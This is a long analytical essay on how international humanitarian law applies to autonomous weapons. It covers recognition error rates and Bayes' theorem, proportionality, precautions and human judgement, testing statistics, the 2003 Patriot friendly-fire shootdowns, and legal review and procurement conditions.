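Suppose that recognition software detects 95 per cent of true targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other objects. Testers could measure both rates before anyone bought the weapon. A commander needs a different number, which is the chance that an object is a target given that the software has flagged it. If *p* is the share of objects in the area that are targets, Bayes' theorem gives this chance as:

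0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

On a stretch of front where half the objects are targets, the probability that an object classified as a target is one is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.005), or about 99 per cent. In a town where one object in 100 is a target, the probability is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0099), or about 49 per cent.

| Out of 10,000 objects | Front | Town |
|---|---|---|
| True targets | 5,000 | 100 |
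| True targets that the software flags | 4,750 | 95 |
| Other objects that the software flags | 50 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 99% | 49% |

The town has so many harmless objects that even a 1 per cent error rate produces more false detections than true ones. The weapon runs the same software in both places, so a single design decision leads to detections that are almost always right at the front but wrong slightly more than half the time in the town.

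Even if the software found every true target, the figure for the town would rise only to about 50 per cent. To reach 99 per cent there, engineers would have to cut the rate of false flags from one in 100 to about one in 10,000.

They might do better by adding a second sensor and letting the weapon fire only when both agree. If the second sensor had the same error rates as the first but made its errors independently, the figure for the town would return to about 99 per cent, and the weapon would miss about a tenth of the targets. In theory, then, good design can make up for a difficult place. In practice the errors of two sensors often coincide, because a bulldozer with an engine as hot as a tank's is also large, slow and made of metal. The example also favours the software by assuming that the 1 per cent error rate stays the same in a town full of objects that may not have been in the tests.

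No designer can supply *p*. It depends on which units have moved in and which families have left, so somebody has to estimate it shortly before launch and notice if it changes. The law sets no percentage that a weapon must reach. But Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and the ICRC considers it indiscriminate to send out a weapon against troop carriers where one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. It also considers an attack indiscriminate if the user does not know what else might trigger the weapon. On that reading, a commander could use this recogniser lawfully at the front but unlawfully in the town, even if government lawyers had approved it.

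### Weighing harm against advantage

To apply the rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b), someone needs to know which people and buildings are near the target, what the explosion would do to them, and what military advantage the attack would bring. Engineers can measure the blast and fragments of a warhead years in advance, but they cannot know then who will be near it when it explodes.

If a military radar stands in an empty field, an attacker who destroys it can expect almost no civilian harm, so the attack is proportionate if it offers any real advantage. If the same radar stands beside a clinic, the attack may kill patients and nurses and leave the surrounding villages without treatment. The ICRC holds that attackers must count indirect harm, such as this loss of treatment, if they can reasonably foresee it, however much later or further away it occurs. A sensor tuned to radar emissions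 registers the same match in both places. The clinic may have opened only last week, in which case a judgment made before then would not have accounted for it.

The attack beside the clinic may be lawful. If the radar is directing missiles at the attacker's aircraft, destroying it may justify some civilian harm. A designer who programs the weapon never to strike near clinics has adopted a stricter policy than the law, perhaps a wise one, but has not made the comparison the law requires between the expected civilian harm and the military advantage of the particular attack.

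The military advantage changes too. Suppose the radar covers the route that bombers will fly tonight. Destroying it this afternoon could save their crews. By tomorrow the raid will be over, and in a week the front may have moved so far that the radar protects nothing the attacker wants to reach. The clinic will still have as many patients, so harm that was not excessive today may be excessive tomorrow. A sensor pointed at the radar could not detect this change, because it is in the attacker's plans rather than at the site.

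A preset limit on harm would not replace this judgement, because it restricts civilian harm without considering the military advantage of the attack. Suppose software holds fire whenever it predicts more than two civilian deaths. Before the raid, this limit might block a lawful attack. After the raid, it would allow the weapon to kill two civilians for almost no gain. Giving each type of target a value, with a higher limit for radars than for trucks, would not solve the problem, because the value of this radar depends on tonight's plan.

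Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by researchers at the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that nobody can fix the relationship between such dissimilar values in numbers. They accept that statistical tools can help the person who decides. Preset limits can still be useful as a ceiling because they can stop some strikes that a careless commander would have allowed, but staying below a limit does not make a strike lawful.

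A limit of zero is different because an attacker who can expect no civilian harm has nothing to weigh. This is why the empty field is such a favourable case for early control, but even there someone needs a current reason to believe that the field is empty. A sensor that detects nobody outside the clinic does not show that the building is empty.

### Precautions before and during an attack

Article 57 sets out what attackers must do to apply these rules. They must do everything "feasible" to verify targets and minimise civilian harm. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so what these duties require depends on the scouts, weapons and time the commander has that day. Attackers must also give effective warning to civilians who may be affected, unless circumstances do not permit it.

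Article 57(3) applies when attacking any of several targets would give a similar military advantage. The commander must choose the target whose attack appears least dangerous to civilians. Suppose destroying either of two radars would open the bombers' route, and one radar is near a clinic while the other is in a field. The commander must choose the one in the field. An aircraft that attacks whichever radar it finds first doesn't make this comparison, so the commander would have to make it beforehand and draw the search area to exclude the radar near the clinic.

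Decisions made early in a weapon's life-cycle determine which of these precautions anyone can take. For example, Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to call off an attack that proves unlawful. If the ministry has bought an aircraft without a recall link, an officer who sees ambulances turn onto the road cannot call it off. A link makes cancellation possible, but someone still has to notice the ambulances and decide whether to cancel.

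Manufacturers might offer technical features in place of some of this work, such as a mechanism that switches the weapon off after a set time. The ICRC argues that neither these features nor the instructions commanders issue before an attack fulfil the duty by themselves, because the duty to cancel an attack continues after launch. It also argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have made feasible. A commander may therefore have to choose an aircraft that people can stop instead of one they cannot, or use no autonomous weapon at all. This seems right, because otherwise a state could reduce its legal duties by buying weapons that act too fast for anyone to interrupt.

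One weakness of the duty to cancel is that it applies only once a problem "becomes apparent". If nobody monitors the weapon, a problem may never become apparent. Nobody expects a gunner to recall a shell that lands within a minute. But an attacker who leaves a weapon to search unmonitored for hours has chosen not to know about problems, and the earlier duties to verify the target and choose suitable means have to keep that choice from being an excuse.

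### Whether a person must do the judging

The assessment therefore needs facts from close to the time of the attack, but the need for such facts does not yet show that a human must make the assessment.

Jensen thinks the law contains no such requirement. In his view, Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't specify who or what must carry it out. If a future weapon could verify targets and estimate harm at least as well as a person, its use would comply. He would hold weapons that use machine learning to the "best application possible" of the law, rather than the best that humans can manage. He cites the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the law's focus on humans as a product of its history that states could revise. He also cites Paul Ney, who said in 2019, as general counsel of the US Department of Defense, that human control can be a useful means of applying the law but should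 not be an end in itself.

This is the legal argument that would most support replacing control over attacks with early control. If a machine could carry out the whole analysis, the people who built and tested it would have made a commander's judgement of each strike unnecessary. But they would have done so by building something that assesses each attack when it happens, not by assessing the attacks themselves. The argument does not support a weapon that only matches heat patterns, which is why Jensen writes about what systems may do in future.

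Jensen also quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, on a difficulty in building such a machine. Software that learns from examples needs somebody to label them correctly. But the terms of IHL are vague, perhaps on purpose, so that commanders can use their judgement and others can challenge it later, and precise labels for "excessive" hardly exist. Better sensors would not remove this problem, although they might make distinction much easier.

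The ICRC, by contrast, holds that people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful, and that they remain accountable for that judgment. Machines may perform technical tasks within the process, but a person must judge whether those tasks are enough in the circumstances. On this view, whoever activates an autonomous weapon must assess every strike it could make, across its whole area and for as long as it is active, taking into account any relevant changes they can reasonably foresee. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on targets, place and time.

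The ICRC does not claim that existing law requires a person to approve every strike. In its view, a commander may finish the main assessment before the weapon takes off. Unlike people who exercise control earlier in the weapon's life-cycle, that commander knows the area, the enemy and the purpose of the mission. In an earlier statement that Boulanin and colleagues quote, the ICRC said that "control in design" alone would not ensure compliance, because real battlefields vary too much.

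The wording of Article 57 partly supports each side. The duties to verify, to choose suitable means and to refrain from disproportionate attacks fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The duty to cancel isn't assigned to anyone in particular, so an automatic system could perhaps perform it. Jensen describes how the negotiators argued over the phrase "those who plan or decide". Switzerland complained that it might burden junior officers with a responsibility that belonged to the high command, and Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden raised similar concerns. According to the official commentary, most delegations wanted a single rule that would also cover junior commanders in close combat.

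Jensen concludes from this history that the phrase covers all levels of command, including those who order autonomous weapons into battle. That answers the complaint that nobody would be accountable, but it fits poorly with the rest of his case. The negotiators were arguing about which people had to make these judgements and were not considering whether a machine might make them. The history therefore does not show that they ruled this out, but it offers little reason to think a commander could leave the whole task to software.

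States have not settled the matter either. The UN expert group agreed in 2019 that human judgement is essential to ensure these weapons are used lawfully. Jensen replies that states have never accepted that a human must take part in selecting and engaging each target. Both statements can be true, because a commander who defines the mission exercises judgement without picking out individual targets.

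Some lawyers focus on the effects of force instead of choosing between human and machine. They argue that the law requires attackers to control those effects, which they can do through decisions before, during and even after a weapon's use. The British government made a similar argument to the UN experts in 2019, saying that human control comes from the cumulative effect of many safeguards across a weapon's life. This view fits part of the protocol well. Article 51(4)(c) prohibits methods and means of combat whose effects nobody can limit as the protocol requires, and a designer can help limit a weapon's effects by shortening its range.

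Early control fits the duty of verification less well, because a weapon with limited effects can still hit the wrong object. A small, accurate warhead can work as designed and hit a civilian bus. Decisions made after use, such as opening an investigation, may prevent another mistake but cannot protect the people on that bus. Proponents of life-cycle control also count decisions during use as a means of control, so they treat early control as a complement to those decisions, and their argument does not show that good design is enough.

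Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, grant Jensen's premise that machines might follow IHL more accurately than soldiers do, but reject his conclusion. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, so a soldier may let an enemy go. A weapon that attacks every lawful target it finds would use force to the full extent the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky regard the freedom to refrain as part of human dignity and of the humanitarian purpose behind the rules. They find some support for a requirement of meaningful human control in the general principles of IHL, and more in human rights law.

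An engineer could program restraint, for example by making the aircraft ignore soldiers who are running away. That would spare some lives, but it would be a general rule, not a person's decision to show mercy to a particular soldier. The officer can still decide not to launch, though the value of that choice depends on how many people the weapon may then kill. The argument is less secure as an account of existing law, because the paper claims only partial support for it in IHL, and a freedom to refrain does not obviously create a duty to preserve the opportunity to do so.

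### How much one attack can cover

If people must judge each attack, it matters what counts as one. Article 49(1) defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", without limiting how large or long an attack can be.

Interpretations differ even on when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. On one interpretation, it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. By then there may be no person involved, so the duties that apply to an attack would arise when nobody can carry them out. Boulanin and colleagues place the start at activation, because from then on the weapon directly endangers anyone in the area who fits its target profile. They draw on a 1982 survey about mines, in which military lawyers generally felt that an attack takes place whenever a mine directly endangers somebody.

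The ICRC agrees about the starting point, and treats each selection and engagement of a particular person or object as a separate attack. Oddly, this means that one press of a button may begin an unknown number of attacks, but it also makes the user answerable for each of them.

Other states favour a larger unit, at least for proportionality. Ten, including Britain, France and Germany, have declared that they assess the military advantage from an attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it, and the US military's manual on the law of war takes a similar position. This makes sense when targets work together. Suppose ten radars form one air-defence system, and one of them stands beside the clinic. Destroying that radar alone might achieve little, but destroying all ten would let the bombers through. The ICRC accepts that a commander may judge each strike in light of the wider operation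 when the strikes belong together in this way, but it insists that the whole must be a finite event with definite limits.

Without such limits, early control starts to look sufficient. Suppose a ministry treated a three-month campaign as a single attack. Before the first launch, its analysts could use the weapon's error rates from testing to estimate the total civilian deaths, then compare them with the advantage of winning the campaign. If the total seemed acceptable, one decision in the capital would cover hundreds of strikes. One of them might kill eight patients at the clinic, a week after the radar had stopped protecting anything, and those deaths would be counted only as part of the total, without anyone having judged whether that strike justified them.

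Several parts of the protocol count against this reading. The advantage must be concrete and direct, and an eventual victory is neither. An object must also offer an advantage in the circumstances ruling at the time. Article 51(5)(a) classes a bombardment as indiscriminate if it treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. That rule covers only places where civilians are concentrated, so it does not settle how many radars in a desert a single attack may include.

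A smaller unit also does not mean that a person must approve every shot. On the ICRC's reading, one decision to activate a weapon can cover several attacks, provided that the person making it can foresee each attack well enough to judge it. An officer who sends a weapon against three warships on an otherwise empty sea for the next twenty minutes can probably do that, but the ministry could not do it for a three-month campaign.

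## Design and testing: how targeting choices are built into a weapon

An officer who sends a weapon against three warships can judge the strikes beforehand only if they know what the weapon will treat as a warship and what it will do if something goes wrong. Engineers decide both long before the mission. Some of their choices look purely technical but determine how much risk civilians will bear.

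### Profiles and labels

A landmine has a very simple target profile. Article 36's *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019) gives the example of an anti-personnel mine that explodes when more than 10 kilograms presses on it and an anti-vehicle mine that explodes at more than 150 kilograms. The designer of the anti-personnel mine may have wanted to hit soldiers, but its spring responds only to weight, so a child can set it off too. A family car can set off the anti-vehicle mine, though a person on foot would not.

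Narrowing a target profile makes the weapon miss some real targets, such as a tank whose engine has gone cold, while broadening it takes in more objects that aren't targets, such as bulldozers. Article 36 notes that a cruder profile may require stricter limits on where the weapon operates, so the designer's choice affects where a commander can use it. The commander still has to find out what in that area would match the profile, including things the designer never meant to hit.

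Machine learning makes this harder to know. Engineers give the software many labelled images instead of specifying a heat pattern, and the software finds a statistical pattern that separates one label from another. The people labelling the images must decide whether a pickup truck with a machine gun on the back is a military vehicle, and whether it still is after someone removes the gun. These decisions affect which trucks the weapon will later attack. But the legality of attacking a particular truck depends on how the enemy is using it at the time, which a label on an old photograph doesn't record.

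Moyes (2019) warns that commanders may not know which characteristics trigger a weapon with a learned profile, and he would prohibit weapons whose triggers they do not know. Training images also come from particular places and seasons. In their foreword to *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report by the Dutch-launched commission on military AI, GC REAIM, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers name the mismatch between training data and the situation on the ground as a military weakness of AI. Boulanin and colleagues write that software may score higher than people in object-recognition tests, but only in narrow conditions, such as sorting pictures from an online database.

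### The threshold as a value judgement

Recognition software usually gives each object a score, and designers choose the score above which the weapon may attack. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities, so that nine in ten of the objects that score 0.90 are tanks. The following illustrative figures are for an area with 1,000 tanks and 10,000 other vehicles.

| Threshold | Tanks struck | Tanks missed | Other vehicles struck |
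|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 500 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 800 | 200 | 17 |
| 0.50 | 950 | 50 | 77 |

If the designer lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.90, the weapon destroys 300 more tanks and 15 more vehicles that are not tanks. Lowering it again to 0.50 adds only 150 tanks, but also 60 other vehicles. Better software would improve the results at every threshold, but somebody would still have to choose which threshold to use.

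That choice implies a rate of exchange between the two kinds of error. Let *B* be the value of destroying a tank and *C* the harm of destroying some other vehicle. If an object has probability *q* of being a tank, attacking it does more good than harm on average only when

*qB* > (1 − *q*)*C*, or equivalently *q* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

A threshold of 0.90 therefore makes sense only if striking the wrong vehicle is nine times as bad as missing a tank. At 0.99 the ratio is 99 to 1, and at 0.50 the two errors are equally bad. The engineer may never have considered this ratio and may have picked 0.90 because it worked well on the test range, but the threshold still builds a ratio of 9 to 1 into the weapon's targeting.

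A high threshold can do more harm than a low one. A tank that the weapon doesn't attack may go on to shell a village, and a missile-defence system that waits for more certainty may let a missile hit a city. The right threshold depends on what the enemy's tanks are doing and who is in the other vehicles, and the engineer knows neither. The scores can also be less reliable in a new place. A score that means a match is almost certainly right at the front may be wrong half the time in a town.

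Designers could let the commander set the threshold. This would bring the value judgement closer to the attack, but it would help only if the commander understood what the number meant and the conditions in which engineers had established it. Even then, the threshold would not determine whether an attack was proportionate, because a score of 0.999 does not show who is standing beside the tank.

### Lost links, stop functions and screens

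An aircraft may lose contact with its operator because of a hill, a fault or enemy jamming, and designers have to decide what it does then. It could fly home, circle without firing or continue to attack. If it flies home, an enemy can defeat it just by jamming the link, so armed forces have a reason to prefer an aircraft that continues. But nobody can then cancel the attack, and the designer's choice does not settle whether the attack is still lawful by that time.

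Designers can also add an abort command and a timer that shuts the weapon down. The ICRC wants a treaty to require that people can intervene in time and deactivate a weapon, and that weapons self-destruct or self-neutralise where necessary. A timer limits how outdated the commander's information can become, but a designer who sets it to 30 minutes cannot know whether refugees will enter the target area after ten minutes.

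An abort command works only if somebody uses it. In 2024 the US warship Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. During that time, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit.

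The screen affects what an operator can notice in time to use that command. Designers might show the heat image, the software's score, or only a symbol that means "tank". The symbol is the quickest to read but gives the operator no way to check whether the software is right. Even a well-designed screen cannot show facts that no sensor detected or that another unit has not passed on.

### What a clean test record proves

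Testers can find out how often a weapon fails under the conditions they choose. Suppose it has an unknown probability *p* of attacking the wrong object in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that it completes *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough failure-free trials that a weapon with a failure rate of *p* would pass them all no more than one time in 20:

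(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, *n* is ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 3,000 trials. Dividing three by the failure rate gives nearly the same answer. If the weapon fails once during testing, the required number rises to about 4,700. Few armed forces would want to fire 3,000 missiles in tests, so testers have a strong reason to use simulations or to fly the sensors past vehicles without firing.

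A failure rate below 1 in 1,000 may still be too high for a weapon that classifies very many objects. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in a theatre with about 60 batteries of the Patriot, an American air and missile defence system. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, estimated that these batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could bring down a friendly aircraft. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a million observations would produce about 1,000 misidentifications, though not all of them would lead to a launch. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

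Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. If a weapon's target profile includes buses and the weapon hits a bus, it has worked as designed, even if that bus was not a lawful target.

### When the results stop applying

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers may learn little more from three thousand runs past the same ten tanks on the same range than from ten runs. They can reduce this problem by varying the vehicles, weather and terrain, but they cannot vary conditions they have not thought of.

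Suppose engineers test the heat-seeking aircraft in a northern winter and an army uses it in a desert in summer, where sunlit rocks may be as warm as engines. The trials were sound, but they measured the failure rate in winter. More winter trials would make that figure more precise, but they wouldn't show how often the aircraft would fail in the desert.

Random trials estimate how often a weapon will meet a confusing object by chance, but an enemy can choose what the sensor detects. An enemy who finds a heat source that fools the software can put one beside every clinic or on every decoy. A failure that occurred once in 10,000 trials could then occur in every attack. Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that an intelligent adversary could easily trick autonomous systems. They thought armed forces could safely use such weapons without direct supervision only where the surroundings were predictable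 or controllable and the enemy had no opportunity to use decoys.

A software update creates a version of the weapon that nobody has tested. Engineers can reasonably rely on most of the old test results if they changed only the colours on a map, but retraining the recognition software to detect a new tank may also change how it classifies buses. They can repeat the old trials cheaply in a simulator, but those trials may not include the vehicles that the new version misclassifies.

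A weapon that keeps learning after an army fields it has no single failure rate to measure. Trials may reveal little about how it will perform once it has changed its own recognition rules. The ICRC considers that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature if its functioning changes after activation so that the user cannot understand or predict what it will do. The advocacy group Article 36 would prohibit weapons that can change the conditions under which they apply force. An army could instead freeze the software before each mission and have engineers test any learned changes before installing them. Each round of learning would then need fresh testing, like any other software update.

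### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Their main job was to stop ballistic missiles, and according to the Defense Science Board, they engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

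On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew saw a symbol on their radar for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. It appeared to be coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself as friendly but received no reply. The crew fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

The British inquiry found that the design of the target profile had contributed to the accident. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria in Patriot's computer covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Designers who had to prepare for any enemy had a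 reason to make the profile broad. But somebody could have narrowed the profile once the army knew where it would be fighting, so this was also a failure to adapt the weapon before deployment.

The inquiry also found faults in training. Instructors had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraqi missiles or how to recognise a false alarm.

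The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so in hindsight firing was the wrong decision. But they believed a missile was about to hit them and followed the rules of engagement. The American inquiry found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

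Better design, better training or better judgement by the battery's crew might have prevented the shootdown, but other things also went wrong. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the aircrew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they saw less of the surrounding air traffic than they should have.

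On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the official American findings. Two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, and each became more confident because the others agreed. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Their agreement would have been good evidence if they had judged independently, but much weaker if they shared a source of error.

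Hawley gives a different account of the order to fire. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the automatic system fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found the F/A-18 while searching for the false target.

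If this account is right, the design fault was that an order to get ready also removed the last barrier to firing. Hawley says the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. The officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what this meant, which suggests a fault in training as well. His own mistake was giving the order and then not stopping the engagement. An army board recommended a reprimand for not stopping it, which Hawley thought unfair because the board was judging with hindsight. US Central Command had said no disciplinary action was warranted. The Defense Science Board noted that investigators often lacked the data to establish exactly what had failed.

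Both aircraft were lost because Patriot was poorly suited to the battlefield. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but that in Iraq there were roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a Cold War system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where the risk of mistaking one object for another was much smaller.

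Hawley reports that similar incidents had occurred in operational tests between the 1991 Gulf War and 2003, and that the army did not act on them. They were still occurring in tests of software upgrades when he wrote in 2017, especially when testers departed from the script. In his experience, most serious testing takes place when development is nearly complete and there is rarely time or money left to redesign anything.

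Air defences still shoot down friendly aircraft. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly destroyed three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks, according to U.S. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six aircrew survived. CENTCOM issued the statement within a day, and it does not show whether software, training or a crew's decision was to blame.

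### Simulation and built-in limits

The UN experts' draft text in March 2026 referred to testing weapons in "realistic simulations". In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the experts that month, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, warned that such tests can indicate the behaviour only of simpler, deterministic weapons, which always respond to the same input in the same way. It said that testers could not reliably assess more complex weapons by simulation, and that people could not meaningfully control many of them anyway. It also argued that developers can reduce algorithmic bias but never eliminate it, which is one of its reasons for wanting to ban weapons that target people.

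The warning about complexity is well founded, but whether a weapon is deterministic probably matters less. Recognition software that has stopped learning can give the same answer to the same image every time and still give a bizarre answer to an image that nobody tested. A simulator makes it practical to run a million trials, but the resulting failure rate applies to the simulated world. If the programmers never included a bulldozer with a hot engine, the trials won't show how the weapon responds to one.

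One reply is that engineers can build in limits that a tired operator would not keep to. An operator near the end of a night shift might let a weapon search for longer than planned or drift outside its area, but a limit in the software does not depend on how alert the operator is. Hawley, who became less optimistic about automation over his career, supports part of this reply. He says that people are very poor at watching a system for hours when nothing unusual happens, and that a highly automated defence is clearly necessary against a large number of ballistic missiles arriving at once.

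Stop Killer Robots could accept much of this. A rule that stops a weapon from firing outside certain coordinates is simple and deterministic, so testers can learn a lot about it from simulation. They can try thousands of positions near the boundary and see what happens if the navigation signal fails. It is much harder to establish whether the weapon will distinguish troop carriers from buses inside the boundary, and someone still has to check who is living there before each launch.

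## Legal review and procurement: what can be required before a weapon is fielded

Test results protect civilians only if somebody can reject or restrict a weapon because of them. Before an army fields a weapon, that power lies mainly with the lawyers who carry out its legal review and the officials who decide whether to buy it and on what terms.

### What a weapons review decides

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The treaty lets governments decide how to conduct the review, including who does it, what evidence the reviewers need and whether to publish the result.

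More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but only a small minority have disclosed that they have a regular review procedure, and they rarely publish their conclusions. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell whether a state has reviewed a particular weapon, let alone how well. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) also point to gaps in the treaty's wording. The treaty does not define "new", so it is unclear when a software update requires another review. It also does not define "weapon, means or method of warfare", so a government could decide that a program that only suggests targets to an officer is none of these and never review it.

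A weapon that nobody could use lawfully, such as one that spreads disease, fails its review. Most autonomous weapons would be lawful in some uses and unlawful in others. According to the official commentary on the protocol, reviewers should consider how the state expects to use the weapon in normal circumstances, but they do not have to foresee every misuse.

Suppose that in March reviewers approve the heat-seeking aircraft for attacks on armour in open country, and in October an officer wants to send it over a particular road. The approval means that the aircraft can be a lawful weapon on roads of that kind. She still has to find out whether refugees have recently started using this one, and whether destroying vehicles there would still help her side. Even the most thorough reviewers could not have known this in March. Trabucco may be right that no treaty requires "meaningful human control"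 of a weapon that has passed its review, but the officer's duties to verify targets and weigh civilian harm still apply.

The value of a review also depends on the evidence. To judge the aircraft, lawyers would need its target profile, its error rates in several kinds of surroundings and an account of what it does when it loses contact with its operator. They rely on the testers and the manufacturer for all of this. At the design stage, reviewers can still ask for a different sensor but have no test results. Shortly before adoption they have the results, but the ministry may already have spent years and a great deal of money on the weapon, and an unfavourable opinion will be unwelcome. Goussac and Boulanin want reviews to start as early as possible and continue as the software changes, which would help with both problems if the ministry has enough lawyers who understand the technology.

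### Conditions on use

Reviewers who find that some uses of a weapon would be unlawful can approve it on condition that nobody uses it in those ways, rather than reject it. For the aircraft, they might allow only flights of up to 30 minutes, outside towns, over roads where civilian vehicles are rare.

Engineers can build the first two conditions into the software as a timer and a map boundary, but not the third, because the aircraft cannot determine who normally uses a road. The reviewers are leaving that judgement to a future commander, so a condition of this kind protects people only if someone exercises control when the weapon is used.

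The commander will probably never read the legal opinion, which may be secret. She learns of the condition, if at all, from a manual, a training course or her orders. The manual's writer might turn "only where civilian vehicles are rare" into "take care in built-up areas", which would not alert her to a country road full of refugees. An instructor with one afternoon might teach the launch procedure and skip the restrictions. A restriction can be lost even if each person is fairly careful. Suppose, for illustration, that a condition passes through four such handovers, each with a 90% chance of preserving it. It would then reach the commander intact only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

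A condition can also reach the commander but no longer suit the circumstances. The reviewers may have assumed an error rate that a later update changed, or the army may have moved the aircraft to a country where farmers drive at night. Patriot's criteria caused a similar problem in 2003 because nobody had narrowed them for Iraq. Reviewers could reduce this risk by stating the facts their approval depends on, so that a commander or planner can recognise when those facts have changed.

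### What a buyer can demand

Procurement officials have a kind of influence that lawyers lack, because the supplier wants to be paid. Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical purchase into six phases:

1. assessing what the armed forces need
2. specifying technical requirements
3. looking for suppliers and inviting bids
4. evaluating bids, negotiating and choosing one
5. managing the contract and delivery
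6. reviewing the result.

With software these phases often overlap or repeat.

At the start, officials can ask whether the army needs an autonomous aircraft or whether a remotely piloted one would do. If they decide it needs an autonomous one, they can require a link for recalling it, a record of what its sensors detected, and a limit on how often it attacks the wrong vehicles in specified surroundings. Goussac and Boulanin warn that such features may be difficult to add later.

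Goussac and Boulanin also want ministries to turn principles such as reliability into concrete specifications, including acceptable error rates and confidence thresholds. A public official, rather than an engineer at a private company, would then decide how many wrongly struck vehicles are acceptable for each tank destroyed. The official would have more authority to make that value judgement, but would know no more than the engineer about who will be on a particular road.

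Suppliers benefit from favourable test results, so Goussac and Boulanin say that states need to be able to check suppliers' claims independently, using their own experts or outside evaluators they trust. In November 2025, Britain began a pilot of this kind, the AI Model Arena, which compares AI models against the Ministry of Defence's benchmarks. The company Advai helped develop it.

A demanding acceptance test achieves little if the contract allows unlimited retests without any improvement to the weapon. Suppose the army must accept the aircraft if it completes 60 trials without attacking a wrong vehicle. An aircraft that makes this mistake in one trial out of 20 will pass with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. But if the supplier may resubmit the same aircraft each time it fails, the chance that it passes at least once in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.95⁶⁰)¹⁰, or about 38 per cent.

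Buyers may also need a right to inspect data and models. Without access to the training images, a ministry can't check whether they included the kinds of buses that run in the region where it expects to fight. Suppliers often treat such material as a trade secret. The Pentagon has demanded some access of this kind for AI that helps people write software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes instructions, in effect since September 2026, under which software teams must record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use. For proprietary software, the suppliers of approved AI services must also let designated authorities audit their use. These instructions don't give anyone the right to inspect the recognition model in a weapon, but a weapons contract could contain similar terms.

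Updates after delivery are the hardest part to manage. Some suppliers offer AI as a service and update it continuously, usually through a cloud platform. Suppose a supplier changes the aircraft's recognition software every month and a legal review takes three months. The army must either fly with unreviewed software or stay about three versions behind. A contract could require the supplier to hold back each new version until the reviewers release it, and to explain what has changed so that they can approve trivial changes quickly.

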